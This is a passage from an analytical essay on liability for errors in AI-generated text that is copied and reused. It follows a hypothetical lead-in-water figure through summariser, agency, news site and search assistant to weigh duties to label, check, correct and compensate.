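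In the water case, this chain would end at a genuine laboratory report, so the missing-source alarm would not go off. An agent would discover the error only if it opened the report and compared the numbers. The levels alone could mislead it, because the journalist's handwritten article might qualify for Level 3, the most trusted, even though its first paragraph contains the machine's figure of 15. The list of sources is therefore the more useful half of the proposal.

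Declarations also take writers time. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) notes that many writers don't know when or how to disclose AI use. It suggests that a platform could track how a writer works with an AI tool, draft the statement automatically and let the writer edit it. This would help an amateur website more than a rule would, but the platform would have to record how people write. The editors in *Generative AI in Publishing* preferred a proportionate approach, in which authors keep specific records where they can, but an honest summary of what the AI was for may be more informative than an incomplete list of prompts.

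### The duty to check

The company that produced the first text often knows most about its weaknesses. The summariser company can measure how often its tool loses a decimal point, and it has the laboratory report that the tool summarised. Later users see only a clean sentence, like the later stages of the financial pipeline that Singh and Pawar built.

But the first company, unlike the later user, doesn't know what the text will be used for. A wrong lead level matters far more to a family with a baby than in a draft that nobody opens. If a summariser company had to prepare for every possible use, it would either check everything to the highest standard or forbid most uses in its contracts.

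These arguments suggest dividing the work. Whoever passes a text on should supply the source or a reference to it, along with any known weaknesses of the tool, so that others can check the text. Whoever relies on the text should check it as carefully as the use demands. The news site can't meet a duty to check the text if it isn't given the source or a reference to it.

The wire-service defence suggests when a later user could reuse a text without checking it. Applied to AI text, it would protect a site that reposted a reliable agency's briefing unchanged and had no reason to doubt it. A site that used a model to turn the briefing into a new article would lose the protection if the model changed the substance. This would give small publishers a rule they can follow and a reason not to let a model alter what they repeat.

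However, courts built the defence around news agencies that employ editors, and it makes sense only if somebody upstream checks the text. Text that looks reviewed often has not been checked. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examines 100 fabricated citations that passed peer review in papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. It also reports that GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection, found more than 50 in submissions to another conference, ICLR 2026, and that reviewers had given some of those papers an average of 8 out of 10. A reader who trusted the citations because of the conference's name would have relied on a check that did not happen.

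In *The Invisible Ripple Effect*, Haber (2026) would put the duty to verify AI output on the individual professional who uses it, because errors gain authority as they pass through institutions. Haber cites AI-written personal finance articles at the news site CNET that contained mathematical errors and also appeared on its sister site Bankrate. Haber argues that general disclaimers provide little protection because people ignore them, and proposes specific warnings (such as telling a lawyer who asks for citations that the cases may be invented) and a required confirmation before export.

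Haber cites an experiment by the consulting firm Accenture in which users found only 54% of the omissions even with likely problems highlighted, and looking into inaccuracies lengthened the task by up to 61%. The experiment was not peer-reviewed, but it suggests that a duty to check at every repetition would be time-consuming and would still let errors through.

Haber suggests a "safe harbour" to keep professionals from avoiding AI altogether. It would protect them from liability for certain errors if they followed their licensing board's latest guidance. This protection resembles the wire-service defence and has the same weakness. If the guidance required the official only to read the briefing before signing, the official would have complied and the 15 would still have gone out.

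### The duty to correct

The duty to correct errors has the strongest case for following a text to its copies, because the person who learns of an error rarely has the copies. McIntosh and Agrawal (2026), in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. It recommended a paper by the food researcher Brian Wansink as the most directly relevant, without mentioning that the journal had retracted it in April 2017. Of the Wansink paper's 94 citations, 19 came after the retraction. Full Fact also found chatbots repeating some false claims after it had published corrections.

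A duty to correct is workable only if the sender has a list of recipients and a recipient can recognise the item, as the laws on personal data and credit files show. A company that sells summaries to forty water agencies meets both conditions. When it discovers that one version of its tool dropped decimal points, it can notify all forty and name the affected files. This takes little effort and has a large benefit, since one customer's complaint then protects the others.

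To track who received a public web page, the agency would have to keep a list of its readers, and requiring that would be worse for the public than the occasional uncorrected copy. Instead, a copy could include the address of its source, and the software that uses the copy could look up the current version. The agency would then publish the correction once, without knowing who reads it.

But this works only if the software checks the source for a notice. The Wansink retraction had been public for nine years when ChatGPT recommended the paper. Search companies can check more easily than amateur publishers, since their assistants already fetch pages for every question. A rule could reasonably require an assistant to look for a correction or retraction notice at the source before repeating a claim about, say, health. The credit rule on deleted entries is also worth borrowing. If a search company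 removed the 15 from its answers after a complaint, it should not repeat the figure a week later just because its assistant found the neighbourhood post.

The duty can also start when an injured person gives notice, which requires no tracking. ASIS International's *Court Holds Google Liable for Incorrect AI Answers* (2026) describes a German case in which Google's AI summaries had falsely linked two Munich publishers to fraudulent schemes. The publishers sent a formal demand, Google did not correct the summaries, and the court held Google responsible for the answers. A rule based on notice places little burden on small sites, which would have to act only when somebody wrote to them, but it protects only people who discover the error.

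Haber would build corrections into services that professionals already consult, such as legal citation databases and medical record systems. A lawyer who looked up a decision would see a warning that it relied on an invented case. Haber concedes that too many warnings would make these systems hard to use, and that somebody would have to decide which errors are significant enough to record.

### The duty to compensate

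Legal economists often argue that whoever could have prevented a harm most cheaply, the "cheapest cost avoider", should pay for it. Perry uses this idea to argue against making everyone in a chain liable. Suppose any one of three people could prevent a $1,000 loss by spending $500. If a court would split the loss equally, each expects to pay $333, which is less than $500, so nobody acts. If one known person would have to pay the full $1,000, that person spends the $500. Perry concludes that when others repost unlawful content online, only the originator should normally be liable.

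In the water case this would put the loss on the summariser company, which could have caught the error with a program that compares numbers. But the low cost of that check weakens the argument, because splitting a loss does the most damage when prevention is expensive. If the check cost $100, each of the three parties would run it even when facing only a third of the loss. Together they would spend $300 on a job that needed $100, though some of that duplication would be worth paying for, since one check can catch what another misses.

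Perry allows exceptions when nobody can identify the originator, when the originator can't pay, or when nobody could have foreseen who would repeat the content or who would read it. A person who adds substantial unlawful content is also responsible for that addition. These exceptions would cover a large share of AI text on the web, where a few rewrites are enough to hide the originator. The cheapest cost avoider also depends on the error. The summariser company was best placed to catch a lost decimal point, the agency to notice that all the samples came from one school, and the search company to notice that its source was two years old.

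Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that liability should fall at the other end of the chain, on the company that operates the AI system. It cites tests in which Google's AI summaries were wrong about 10% of the time, and calculates that at more than five trillion searches a year, this comes to 16,000 wrong summaries every second. That figure assumes every search produces a summary. It accepts that some products, such as AI lawyers and doctors, might not survive if their operators had to pay for mistakes.

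This works well when the operator's own system invents the falsehood. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario because its AI summary falsely identified him as a sex offender. It would work less directly when a system faithfully repeats the 15. The search company would pay the resident for an error it didn't make, but it would then have a reason to favour pages that show their sources.

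Combining the two looks better than either alone. The injured person could claim from the nearest party that owed them care, and that party could recover the money from whoever introduced the error. Perry describes a legal doctrine called indemnity, which shifts the burden in this way to the party better placed to avoid the accident. The agency can recover from the summariser company only if it can show which file contained the 15, so each party would have a financial reason to keep records of what it received and from whom.

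Even without a legal rule, some blame for errors in a copy already goes back to its source. ASIS International reports a BBC finding that people hold the source cited in an AI summary at least partly responsible for the summary's errors. If an assistant misquoted a laboratory's correct report, some readers would blame the laboratory.

### Three regimes in the water case

Suppose the laboratory notices the false figure a month after publication. If each party's duties end when it passes the text on, the agency corrects its own page and perhaps complains to the summariser company, but nobody has to tell the news site or the resident who runs the neighbourhood website.

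If all four duties follow every copy, the summariser company has to find the article and the post, which it has never heard of, and the news site has to check a report it doesn't have. The resident, who pasted a chatbot's answer into a neighbourhood website, bears the heaviest burden relative to means, owing a label, a check, a correction and possibly money. A sensible resident would stop posting. A local news site might also stop, which courts created the wire-service defence to prevent.

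Under a one-step regime modelled on food law, the agency corrects the briefing, informs the news sites that receive it every week, and reports the error to the summariser company. The company finds the faulty version of its tool and warns its other customers. The news site corrects its article and leaves the source visible. When the next resident asks, the assistant fetches the corrected article and answers 1.5.

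The neighbourhood post remains wrong because the resident copied the answer without a link, so a correction to the answer does not reach it. Food law has the same gap once food is sold to shoppers, and fills it with public notices. The agency could also publish a notice, and the assistant could narrow the gap by putting its source in the same sentence as the figure, so that anyone who copied the sentence would probably copy the source.

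### A text merged from fifty sources

Suppose the agency has a model write an annual overview of water quality from fifty documents, some written by people and some by other models. The overview needs a label because a model wrote it, whatever its sources were. As with the weekly briefing, a reader who doubts one sentence couldn't tell from a list of sources which document to check.

*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) describes a record that suits this case better, designed for agents with long-term memory. It stores raw evidence and claims in a graph, linking each claim to whatever it rests on and recording the rule that produced each derived claim. The design separates several questions that are easily confused: whether a claim is in the agent's accepted memory, whether its stated author signed it, and whether the evidence beneath it meets the standard for release. Like the claim-by-claim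 record for the lead figure, the graph would show which sentences in the overview a correction affects.

Correction notices could still pile up. Say that each text needs c corrections a year for its own mistakes, draws on k sources, and has to change with chance m whenever one of them changes. If the sources are themselves merged texts of the same kind, the yearly number of corrections per text, r, satisfies

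r = c + kmr

and settles at c/(1 − km), as long as km is below 1. With fifty sources, c = 0.02 and m = 0.01, r is 0.04, so each text receives about two notices a year. With m = 0.1, km is 5, and each layer of texts issues about five times as many corrections as the layer before. A travelling duty to correct therefore needs a filter, so that people pass on a notice only when it changes something in their own text. Even then it stays manageable only if most source corrections leave the merged text untouched.

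Checking all fifty sources at five minutes each would take more than four hours. The agency could instead check the lead figures and skip the paragraph on the history of the waterworks. No source's author could make that choice for it.

Making every source of the text pay compensation would not work. A $1,000 loss split equally would come to $20 per source, far too little to make anyone more careful. The agency chose the sources, could have read any of them, and published the result, so it should pay for the loss. If the records identify who supplied the faulty sentence, the agency should be able to recover the money from that supplier.

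Some errors first arise when documents are merged. If one document gives the lead level as 1.5 and another as 15, each may look fine by itself, and only the party that merges them has both. If that party's model averages the two and reports 8.25, comfortably below the limit, the false figure appears in neither document.
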